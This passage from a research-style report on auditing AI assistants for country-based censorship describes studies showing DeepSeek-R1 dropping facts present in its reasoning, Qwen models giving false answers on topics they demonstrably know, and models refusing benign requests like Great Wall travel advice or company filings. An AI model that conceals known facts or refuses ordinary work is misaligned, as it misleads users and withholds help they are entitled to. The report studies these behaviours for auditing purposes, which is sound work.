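| DeepSeek and Qwen (China) | No, they refused most in Arabic | Yes |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu, China) | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
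| Gemini with its default filters (United States) | No clear pattern | Yes, and about people from other developed countries |

The Russian models fit the idea best, although YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Some of its refusals were polite evasions. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine.

Gemini's result shows that a home-country pattern does not prove a legal cause. No American law requires Google to withhold descriptions of American politicians, so the company's own caution is a more likely reason.

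To measure soft restrictions, Noels and colleagues checked whether an answer left out a crime, another serious charge, or an achievement that at least 80 percent of the models had mentioned. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out such points. The evidence for this is thin because the models agreed on at least one crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China, so a single person changes a model's score on crimes by 11 percentage points. Most of the models used to decide which points an answer should include were also Western.

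*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) gives clearer evidence that counting refusals is not enough. Human reviewers read 128 answers in Chinese from four models and judged that 94 percent of Qwen's and 78 percent of DeepSeek's used Communist Party propaganda framing.

### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions a fact that the answer omits, the model had the fact available. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared reasoning with answers in this way to audit DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. The researchers asked the model, in Chinese and through the API, to comment on each of 646 topics about which Chinese censors had suppressed articles.

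Twelve topics produced an error or a blank reply. For the rest, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. The score was zero for 72 topics, about 11 percent, because the model used words from the topic in its reasoning but none of them in its answer.

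The censored topics had significantly lower scores overall than the 20 comparison topics, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics and the wildfires in Maui. None of the comparison topics scored zero, but that alone proves little, because even if 11 percent of all topics scored zero, a set of 20 would contain none about 10 percent of the time.

The score counts words rather than facts. If the model notes in its reasoning only that the user is asking about a protest and that the answer should avoid it, the protest still counts as present. An auditor therefore has to read the reasoning to learn whether the model withheld a fact or just changed the subject.

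The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. On dozens of topics, V3 used words such as "transparency" and "government" where R1 did not, which the researchers see as a sign of suppression. But V3 also used words for "review", "suggestion" and "improve" that were missing from R1's answers. V3 may sometimes have responded as if asked for feedback on a draft, in which case the missing words are weak evidence of censorship.

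### Missing knowledge and denied knowledge

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that a model has but usually denies. They tested two open-weight Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong movement. An American model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, and a model from Google checked them.

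The Qwen models often gave false answers to these questions but occasionally gave correct ones with specific details. A model that had never learned the facts would be very unlikely to guess those details.

The researchers then trained the models further on honest answers about unrelated subjects. They asked each question ten times and measured the share of facts that a model stated more often than it contradicted. For the smaller model, this share rose from 26 percent to 73 percent. Since the extra training contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, the additional facts must have come from the model's earlier training.

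The models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, the Qwen models judged them nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini did.

This approach can prove that a model has learned a fact, but not that it hasn't. The smaller model may never have learned the remaining 27 percent of the facts, or it may still have been suppressing some of them. The percentages also do not show how often Qwen suppresses facts in general, because the researchers picked questions that it tended to answer falsely.

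Liu and colleagues used a similar idea to study refusals. They asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, and found that the models could distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people. So when these models refuse mere criticism, they are not simply mistaking it for a call to protest.

### Taking the politics out of a request

A model may refuse a political request because the request is harmful rather than because it is political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes. They prepared 3,600 politically sensitive requests, half of them based on censored tweets, then replaced each with the neutral question "Can you answer questions about" followed by its topic. Refusal rates fell for all seven models tested, for example from 38.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 and from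 37.4 to 7.0 percent for GPT-4o.

The paper interprets these numbers in two conflicting ways. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship, but its method counts the remaining refusals as censorship. A fall is ambiguous because the new wording removes both the political details and any harmful instruction, and no longer asks the model to do anything. A remaining refusal is better evidence because the model is declining a topic even though the request is harmless.

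Two of the remaining refusal rates are misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 26.7 percent on the neutral questions leaves out the 87 percent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Including them lowers the rate to 3.5 percent. The model listed as DeepSeek R1, with a rate of 11.8 percent, is a Llama model trained on R1's output. Casademunt and colleagues excluded the same model from their study because it gave far fewer false answers than R1 itself, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to DeepSeek's own models.

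A clearer test would change one thing at a time. An auditor could write one version of a request that removes only the political content and a second that removes only the harmful instruction. The requests about lawful activity in Beijing and Washington come close to the second version.

### Home-country restrictions abroad

In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 questions on about 30 topics to DeepSeek V3, Ernie and Qwen. It set its test accounts to New York, where no law requires a chatbot to follow the Chinese government's line. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Chinese, so the user's language cannot be the main cause of those results.

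When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it began to name scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name, appeared. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". The restrictions the testers found therefore included both deleted answers and false or one-sided ones.

In July 2025, DeepSeek gave only vague answers about an ongoing scandal over lead poisoning among children in China. Missing knowledge might explain the vagueness, since the model's training text may have been too old to cover the event. But the answers also expressed firm confidence that the Party's leadership would resolve such problems, which is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone.

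The article shows that Chinese restrictions reach users abroad, as Ablove and colleagues also found in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Because it gives no refusal rates and does not compare these accounts with accounts set to China, it does not show that the restrictions are as strict abroad as in China.

These restrictions can affect people who are not asking about politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal.

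*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found a similar problem in business documents. Three DeepSeek models all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Eight models from Chinese providers refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts, but the non-Chinese models never refused.

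### What a local run isolates

The same financial study found no refusals by Kimi K2.6, but it accessed the model through another company's servers. It warns that Moonshot's own API might still have blocked some of the questions. A refusal rate therefore reflects both the model and how the auditor accessed it.

Running an open-weight model locally removes the developer's filters, hidden instructions and country signals, so any restriction that remains must be in the model itself. When Lipphardt and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 locally, most of its moderation remained. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models treated requests about China differently from the same requests about other places.

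Running the model locally does not show whether the restriction came from its initial training text or from later fine-tuning. Some developers also publish the version from before fine-tuning, and a restriction that is absent from that version must have come later. The comparison is difficult because a model without fine-tuning often continues a question instead of answering it. Even if fine-tuning is the source, the developer may have been following the law, going further than the law required, or copying another model's answers.

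A local test also doesn't show what users of the company's own app will see, because the app may run a different version and add filters.

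## Designing an audit that isolates the effect of country

The Oversight Board sent all its requests from Australia. The 12-country study varied the network address by country, but it didn't repeat its requests and used different models in different countries. An auditor might want to know whether an assistant restricts people in Thailand more than people in Australia. A better audit would test one product that works in both countries, control every signal the product might use to determine the user's country, and measure how much its answers vary when those signals stay the same.

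### Sixteen combinations of country signals

The auditor gives each of four signals an Australian and a Thai value:

| Country signal | Australian value | Thai value |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Connection in Sydney | Connection in Bangkok |
| Account country | Account opened with an Australian phone number | Account opened with a Thai phone number |
| Device region | Region setting and declared location in Australia | Region setting and declared location in Thailand |
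| Language | English | Thai |

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. To find the effect of the network address, the auditor averages the refusal rate over the eight combinations with a Bangkok address and subtracts the average over the eight with a Sydney address. Both groups contain the same combinations of the other three signals, so the effects of those signals cancel out. The auditor can use the same answers to calculate the effects of account, device and language.

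Changing one signal at a time would take fewer tests but could miss a rule that depends on two signals together. Apple's availability rule for phones bought outside mainland China, for example, depends on both location and account. An auditor who started with an all-Australian phone and changed either signal alone would miss it.

If testing all 16 combinations costs too much, the auditor can test only the eight that have an even number of Thai values. These eight tests still give the average effect of each signal, as long as no rule depends on three signals at once. But the auditor can't use them to separate a joint effect of network and account from a joint effect of device and language, so Apple's rule would be hard to identify.

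Leaving a signal blank does not make it neutral. When Chen and Koudas declared no location to ChatGPT's API, it responded to 63 percent of questions about nearby services by asking for a city or postcode. When it searched, its sources resembled those it used for American cities. An auditor who compared "Thailand" with a blank setting would be comparing Thailand with something close to the United States.

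Language needs similar care because a model may use it to guess which country's rules the user is asking about. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found this in both American and Chinese models when the user didn't name a country. System prompts mostly changed the form of the answers without removing the pattern. If someone asks in Thai whether insulting the head of state is legal, an answer about Thai law reflects a reasonable guess about which country they mean, not a restriction. Each question should therefore name the country it concerns.

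Some studies partly separate language from location. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), an audit of the AI summaries above search results, ran the same 120 English queries on Google for 11 countries and added queries in other languages for five countries. However, its Chinese results came only from Baidu, so any difference between China and the rest could be due to the search engine.

### Checking where an address is

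A VPN server labelled "Thailand" may be in another country. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, by Dowling, Martins and Donnini of IPinfo, reports that 17 of 20 VPN providers sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they advertised. Two providers' servers advertised as being in Mogadishu, Somalia, were in Nice and London. IPinfo sells location data and so benefits from doubts about competing databases, but auditors can check such claims themselves by timing a server's replies.

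The time a server takes to reply limits how far away it can be, because data travels at a limited speed. *ICLab* (2019), which describes a platform for measuring internet censorship, assumes a maximum of 153 kilometres per millisecond over long distances. If a computer in London gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a server advertised as Thai, the server is at most 153 × 10 / 2 = 765 kilometres away, so it can't be in Thailand. ICLab could confirm only 55 of the 216 countries that its VPN providers advertised, although its cautious test probably rejected some servers that were in the advertised country.

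*Not All Roads Lead to Rome* used two checks on the location of each VPN address. A location database had to agree with the advertised country, and then a measuring device in the same city had to get a reply from the address in under one millisecond. Of 221 addresses, 24 failed the first check and 24 the second. The researchers discarded all data from those 48. They also recorded the address before and after each page load, in case the VPN switched servers.

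An AI audit depends on both the server's physical location and the country the assistant's company assigns to its address. The company will usually look up the address in a database, and some databases repeat what the VPN provider declared. The company may therefore treat traffic from Nice as Somali, which lets the auditor test its Somali rules without a server in Somalia. The physical location still matters if a national firewall or a nearby data centre affects the answer. The safest choice is an address that passes the timing test and is listed under the same country in several databases.

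Auditors can avoid the VPN by using ordinary home or mobile connections, but they still depend on the geolocation database to place them in the right country. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026) tested four major databases against 37,302 known locations in 175 countries and found large gaps in accuracy, with worse results for mobile networks and for the Global South. If an error places a real user in the wrong country, a product that relies on the database will apply that country's rules.

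### Questions, timing and records

Each sensitive question needs a matching neutral question that is about the same country and asks for the same kind of answer. "What have people criticised the King of Thailand for?" could be paired with "What have people criticised Bangkok's bus service for?" Both ask for criticism, so a general reluctance to criticise would affect the answers to both. The neutral questions that Yadav and colleagues used are a less suitable model, because the rewriting that removed the politics also removed the task.

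The auditor should send each question from all combinations within a few minutes, in random order and each time in a new chat with memory turned off. When Chen and Koudas repeated their tests from the same Canadian connection three days later, the overlap between cited sources had fallen by up to 0.05 more than repeat variation could explain. This drop is small compared with the effect of 0.4 they found for Gemini, but an auditor looking for a small effect could mistake it for a difference between countries.

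For every attempt, the auditor records the time, the model and app version, the full answer and any error. If the assistant displays a notice, the auditor also records whether it mentions a country or a law. Browser traffic can help show which layer blocked an answer.

Search queries and citations are also worth saving. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's sources differed with the declared location even when its search queries didn't mention a place, so the search engine must have used the location separately. If the Bangkok answer lacks a fact that the Sydney answer contains, but the pages cited in Bangkok mention it, the assistant had the fact and left it out.

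### Testing whether both users get the same model

An unannounced change to the model during an audit can look like an effect of country. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to detect changes to a model behind an API. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, the unit of text that a model writes at each step. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers averaged them over repeated requests and tested whether the averages had changed. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year.

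Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models, for more than four months. An endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks showed about 2.2 likely changes a year, and one at Chutes about 0.8. If changes arrive at a steady rate, a three-month audit would have a 42 percent chance of encountering at least one change at Fireworks and an 18 percent chance at Chutes. But only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities.

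In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes to a model using only the text it returns. They set the model to its least random setting, at which it normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. They then looked for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, so that the answer still varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. An auditor can collect such prompts before the audit and rerun them each day.

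To compare the models that users in Bangkok and Sydney get, the auditor can use a test from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The researchers gave each endpoint 25 beginnings of Wikipedia passages, asked it to continue them, and collected about ten continuations of each. They scored the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test combines the average similarities:

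distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within Bangkok, 0.30 within Sydney and 0.24 between them. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. Shuffling the Bangkok and Sydney labels many times shows how often a distance that large would arise by chance. Passages on harmless subjects are suitable for this test because a filter on political topics should not affect them.

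The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models did not match the versions Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test works less well when the auditor can compare only characters, not tokens, as on most consumer websites. Even then, it almost always distinguished different models, except for some closely related Llama models.

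A difference does not prove that the company uses two models, because *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also change a model's output through sampling settings and default system prompts. A system prompt used only for Thai users would itself be a finding, but this test could not distinguish it from another model. For an open-weight model, the auditor can also compare each endpoint with a copy on a local computer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this and allows for a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests.

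### The estimate and a worked example

The auditor measures the gap between countries on sensitive questions and subtracts the gap on neutral ones:

effect = (sensitive, Bangkok − sensitive, Sydney) − (neutral, Bangkok − neutral, Sydney)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both kinds of question equally, such as an overloaded server that returns more errors in Bangkok. It does not remove a problem that affects only the sensitive questions, such as a search engine with fewer Thai pages about the monarchy.

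The following numbers are illustrative. An auditor asks 100 sensitive and 100 neutral questions, five times each, from a Bangkok and a Sydney address, with the other signals unchanged:

| Questions | Refused from Bangkok | Refused from Sydney | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 of 500 (18%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 6 points |
| Neutral | 20 of 500 (4%) | 15 of 500 (3%) | 1 point |

The estimated effect is 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points. To compare it with repeat variation, the auditor shuffles the ten answers to each question, labels five "Bangkok" and five "Sydney" at random, and recalculates the effect across all questions. Repeating this procedure 10,000 times shows what effects arise by chance. If 200 of the 10,000 shuffles give an effect of at least five points in either direction, the p-value is about 0.02.

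This shuffle tests only whether location mattered for these questions. Suppose the six-point gap comes entirely from six questions that the assistant always refused when asked from Bangkok and never when asked from Sydney. Random variation between repeats would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the shuffle would give an extremely small p-value. But another set of 100 questions might contain only one such question, or none.

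To generalise beyond the six questions, the auditor has to treat each question as one piece of evidence. If refusals on each question were equally likely to lean either way, all six would lean the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 percent. That is much weaker evidence than thousands of shuffled answers seem to offer. An auditor should report both results, because a restriction on six questions about the king may be real and important even if it is weak evidence of a restriction on Thai politics in general.

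### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose the true refusal rates are 12 percent in Sydney and 18 percent in Bangkok. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For separate sets of questions in the two countries, the standard formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.18 − 0.12)² ≈ 550

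The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. The auditor therefore needs about 550 independent questions per country. Subtracting the gap on neutral questions adds some noise, which raises the number to about 680 of each kind if the assistant refuses 3 percent of neutral questions in both places.

Asking the same questions in both countries usually reduces the number needed, because a question that is provocative in one is likely to be provocative in the other. If the assistant refuses 7 percent of the sensitive questions only in Bangkok and another 1 percent only in Sydney, about 170 sensitive questions would be enough, not counting neutral ones. An auditor can estimate these percentages in a small pilot but should not assume them beforehand.

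Repeating questions helps much less than adding new ones. If an assistant refuses a question once, it will probably refuse it again, so the second answer adds little. With m repeats and a correlation r between answers to the same question, the repeats are worth this many independent observations:

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, five repeats give as much information as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent answers. An auditor who asks 110 questions five times each has 550 answers but only about as much information as 131 independent questions would give. For an input filter that blocks the same text every time, the correlation is close to 1 and repeats add almost nothing. An output filter might behave more like a correlation of 0.2, where five repeats give as much information as about 2.8 independent answers.

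The auditor still needs the repeats to measure how much an assistant's answers vary when the same question is asked again. Lipphardt and colleagues write that they would ideally have asked each statement five times and used the majority result. Keeping all five results is better. If an assistant refuses a question twice in five attempts from Sydney and three times in five from Bangkok, a majority vote records "answered" for Sydney and "refused" for Bangkok, although the counts differ by only one.

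With 100 sensitive and 100 neutral questions, 16 combinations and five repeats, the full design requires 16,000 answers. Collecting them on a single connection would take more than 13 days at 150 questions every three hours, the limit used in one study of chatbot websites. An auditor with a fixed budget could use two or three repeats and ask more questions instead.

### Comparing more than two countries

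Twelve countries make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If an assistant treats all of them the same and the auditor tests each pair at the 5 percent level, about three pairs will look different by chance.

Holm's correction, which Lipphardt and colleagues used, keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent or less. The auditor sorts the 66 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 66. If it passes, the next faces 0.05 / 65, then 0.05 / 64, and so on. At the first failure the auditor stops and treats all remaining pairs as unproven. Here is an illustration with four of the p-values:

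| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.05 / 66 = 0.00076 | Different |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.05 / 65 = 0.00077 | Different |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.05 / 64 = 0.00078 | Not proven, stop |
| 4 | 0.0100 | Not tested | Not proven |

Without the correction, all four would have counted as differences.

Stricter thresholds require more data. To have an 80 percent chance of getting a p-value below 0.00076 when the rates are 12 and 18 percent, the auditor needs about 1,250 independent questions per country instead of 550. Deciding in advance which pairs of countries matter reduces the number of questions needed. Comparing 11 countries with one baseline takes 11 tests, and the strictest threshold is then 0.0045.

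Holm's correction adjusts only for the number of tests. It cannot fix p-values calculated as if repeated or translated versions of a question were independent, or a comparison in which one country had fewer models.

### Correcting for classifier errors

An audit with thousands of answers usually needs software to label the refusals, and the software makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true refusal rate is p, the software will report:

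observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the refusals it catches, and the second is the ordinary answers it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Oversight Board published the figures needed to apply it: its classifiers had a sensitivity of 201 / 206 = 0.976 and a specificity of 179 / 184 = 0.973. If these classifiers reported a refusal rate of 20 percent, the corrected rate would be:

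p = (0.20 + 0.973 − 1) / (0.976 + 0.973 − 1) = 0.173 / 0.949 = 18.2 percent

A weaker classifier distorts a comparison much more. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, true rates of 12 and 18 percent would appear as 22.8 and 26.7 percent, and the gap between them would shrink from 6 points to 3.9.

Classification errors that differ between languages can create a gap even when the true rates are equal. Suppose the true rate is 15 percent in both English and Thai and the sensitivity is 0.95 in both, but the specificity is 0.97 in English and 0.90 in Thai. The measured rates would be 16.8 percent for English and 22.8 percent for Thai. The neutral questions would cancel most of this false gap if the classifier made mistakes on them just as often. But a classifier that reacts to sensitive subjects, as the one in the 12-country study may have done, would make fewer mistakes on the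 neutral questions, so they would cancel less of the gap.

The auditor therefore needs hand-labelled answers in each language, and preferably from each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an auditor can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

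The error rates are estimates too. The Board's specificity is based on five mistakes in 184 answers, which is just about compatible with a true value of 0.94. At that value, the corrected rate in the example would be 15.3 percent instead of 18.2 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty and a way to choose which answers to label by hand to narrow it.

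*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, shows how to do the same when the data come in groups. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study drew whole papers at random, varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the confidence interval. In a country audit, the auditor would draw whole questions, each with all its repeats.

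### Coding omissions and changes of substance

An assistant can answer every question in both countries and still tell people in Bangkok less. To measure such soft restrictions, the auditor first lists the facts that each answer should contain. For a question about Thailand's lèse-majesté law, the list might include the maximum sentence, the fact that anyone can file a complaint, and calls by United Nations experts to repeal the law. Reviewers then compare each answer with the list, using codes such as these:

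| Code | Example for the maximum sentence or the purpose of the law |
|---|---|
| Stated | "Each offence can bring up to 15 years in prison." |
| Weakened | "The law provides for penalties." |
| Missing | The answer does not mention punishment. |
| Contradicted | "Courts can only impose fines." |
| Official position added | "The law protects national unity," presented as a fact |

Native speakers should review the answers in the original language. Thai has a special vocabulary for royalty, and a translation may hide the difference between ordinary respect and official praise. The reviewers should not know which network, account or device an answer came from. They will still see its language, so the cleanest comparison is between Thai answers collected in Bangkok and Thai answers collected in Sydney.

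The auditor can analyse the codes the same way as refusals. Suppose answers to sensitive questions state an average of 6.4 of ten listed facts when asked from Bangkok and 8.1 when asked from Sydney, and the averages for neutral questions are 8.3 and 8.5. The effect is (6.4 − 8.1) − (8.3 − 8.5) = −1.5 facts per answer, even if the assistant refused no questions.

At least two people should code each answer independently. The Oversight Board's reviewers did this for refusals and reached an agreement score of 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on whether a sentence "weakens" a fact will probably be lower. If two reviewers often disagree about one code, the auditor should rewrite the code's definition and have them start again on new answers.

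*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) used a quicker method. Two annotators compared AI summaries from several American cities with those from a reference city and found no significant differences in content. This method doesn't require a list of facts, but Google often rewords a summary even for an identical search, so the auditor would also need to compare summaries from the same city. The annotators would also find no difference if both cities received the same incomplete summary.

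### Duties to testers, companies and readers

Local testers and account holders face the most danger. Thai courts can impose up to 15 years in prison for each insult to the king, and the company that runs an assistant may keep every question with the user's phone number. An auditor should not ask someone in Bangkok to request a flyer against the king. Factual questions are less risky, but they can still put testers in danger, so a lawyer who knows Thai law should review them first. Testers need to understand the risk, be able to stop at any time, and stay anonymous in the auditor's records.

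Routing questions through someone's home connection can shift the risk to that person. Commercial services rent out home internet addresses, and the householder may not know what passes through. For dangerous questions, a verified VPN server in a data centre is less realistic than a home connection but more responsible. If an account uses a Thai phone number registered to a real person, the risk can likewise fall on that person.

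Reviewers also deserve protection. Lipphardt and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board before showing colleagues the offensive statements in their collection. They also limited how fast they sent requests and, where possible, told the companies not to use the statements for training.

Terms of service may forbid automated access, false account details or attempts to disguise a location. An auditor can ask the company for permission, but if the company knows which accounts belong to the audit, it could treat them differently. A better agreement would set a time period and a maximum number of requests without identifying the accounts.

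Legal protection for auditors is incomplete. In the United States, a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* in 2020 that researchers who broke job websites' terms of service to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law. But an audit of political refusals may not count as security research, and neither the ruling nor the policy prevents a company from closing an auditor's account or suing for breach of contract. Auditors elsewhere need advice on the law in their own country and where their testers live.

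Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to obtain internal data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The data could include how often a filter blocked answers in each member state, which outside tests cannot measure directly.

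This access covers an AI assistant only if the assistant is, or is part of, a designated service. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to freedom of expression. A comparison of Germany and Hungary would qualify, but one of Thailand and Australia would not, unless Thai restrictions also affected users in Europe. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

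The auditor should publish the questions, settings, dates, versions, coding rules and individual results so that readers can repeat the test. Lipphardt and colleagues released their statements, translations, answers and classifier. Full release lets others find mistakes, but it also lets companies adjust their products to the published questions. An auditor can keep some questions back for a later test.

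Some material may be too dangerous to release. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, examined how a Qwen model frames political subjects and included a written redaction policy. They published only aggregate results for that part and withheld the political prompts, the transcripts and the text excerpts that most strongly activated the model's political features.

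They gave three reasons for withholding the material: others could reuse the prompts to draw out politically sensitive content, publication could endanger collaborators with ties to the countries concerned, and readers might circulate excerpts without their context. Researchers who can document an audit purpose may request the material through the host institution.

The policy protects people, but it makes the political findings harder to check. A narrower policy might be enough for the Thai audit. The auditor could publish the neutral questions, identify each sensitive question by number when reporting its results, and withhold the wording only where it could endanger someone. If the auditor also published a digital fingerprint of the withheld file before the test, an approved researcher could later confirm that the questions had not been changed.

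## When following local law is defensible and when it misleads users

An audit can show that an assistant tells people in Bangkok less than people in Sydney, but not whether the company has done anything wrong. That depends on whether the law behind the difference is legitimate, whether the company should obey it, and whether the company must tell users about the restriction. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

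A company that considers Germany's ban on Nazi propaganda fair may still owe a user in Berlin an explanation when the ban removes part of an answer. A company may also obey a law it considers unjust because disobeying would put an employee in prison. It can also mislead people the law doesn't apply to, as when Gemini cited Thai law to a user with an Australian address.

Legitimacy is the hardest of these to agree on. In testimony to the US Senate, Wong (2008), then a lawyer at Google, distinguished limits that reflect shared morality, such as bans on child pornography, from limits rooted in culture and history and from political censorship. Wong counted Thailand's law against insulting the king as cultural, like India's laws against insulting religion, and named China and Iran as political censors. In 2026, however, the Oversight Board put Thailand and China in the same restrictive group.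 A law can both protect a revered institution and silence critics of the government, so a company cannot decide whether it is legitimate just by labeling it cultural or political.

### The case for compliance

Companies have the strongest reason to obey local law when it is made democratically. German voters can elect a parliament that repeals a speech law, and German courts can strike it down, but neither can remove a company's manager in California. If that manager ignores the law because he or she would have voted against it, the people who live under it lose their say.

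Free societies disagree about speech for understandable reasons. Germany, because of its history, punishes Nazi propaganda that the United States protects. India restricts insults to religion partly because they have set off riots. An assistant that applied one rule in all three countries would override the choices of at least one of them.

When executives abroad defy a local law to defend free speech, they can put at risk the freedom of local employees who had no part in the decision. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian app stores after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

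Most questions are not about politics. A user in Shanghai can still get useful help with a tax form or a physics problem from an assistant that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. If the company refuses to filter and the government blocks the whole service, that user loses that help, and people who want to know about the crackdown still get no answer.

The argument from democracy is weaker when a law restricts criticism of the government. Voters can repeal a bad law only if they can hear what is wrong with it, so such a law damages the process that gives laws their authority. Holding elections doesn't prevent this. Turkey, for example, elects its president but also prosecutes people for insulting him. Defenders of compliance may reply that companies are poor judges of which laws deserve obedience, since they profit from approving of the laws in large markets. This is a good reason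 to rely on a public standard rather than a company's own judgement, but not a reason to obey every law.

The company is partly responsible for the danger to its staff, because it can often serve a country without having employees there, although some governments require a local office for access.

### The case against

A company that filters for a government does part of the government's censorship. When Chinese chat and streaming companies wrote their own keyword lists, their employees decided what to suppress. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* (2006) describes a much more serious form of complicity. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about four critics of the government, and the courts convicted all four. A company that depends on a government's licence will find it harder to refuse demands to block words or to hand over information about critics.

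Compliance can also invite further demands. It shows the government that filtering is technically possible and that the company is willing to do it. As the company gains customers in the country, it also has more to lose. AI companies are particularly exposed because they replace their models so often. Apple, for example, needs Chinese approval for later updates to its AI models, and officials can ask for more with each one.

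The third danger is that assistants entrench official accounts of events. Readers of a state newspaper know who publishes it, but the same account looks independent when it comes from an assistant with a foreign brand. If people copy the answers onto websites, developers may train later models on them. Waight and colleagues showed that state media in training text can shift a model's answers, though their experiments did not cover model-written text.

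Defenders of compliance have a reasonable reply to all three objections. They argue that if a foreign company leaves, a domestic company will do the same filtering, perhaps more thoroughly, and the foreign company will no longer be able to moderate anything. A company that stays can also limit further demands by announcing in advance what it will not do, as Google tried to do in China.

### Google in China

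Until January 2006, Google served users in China an unfiltered Chinese-language version of google.com from servers abroad. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, company vice president Schrage (2006) explained to the US Congress why this had stopped working. China's network operators filtered the traffic so heavily that the site was unreachable about 10 percent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as Baidu's. Many searches on political subjects never reached Google's servers. Baidu's share of the search market had grown from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent.

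Google could speed up its service in China only by putting servers there. That required a licence, which obliged Google to remove illegal content. It launched a filtered site, google.cn, with three safeguards. Google would tell users whenever it had removed results, keep the unfiltered site available, and not host email or blogs in China, so it would hold less personal data there.

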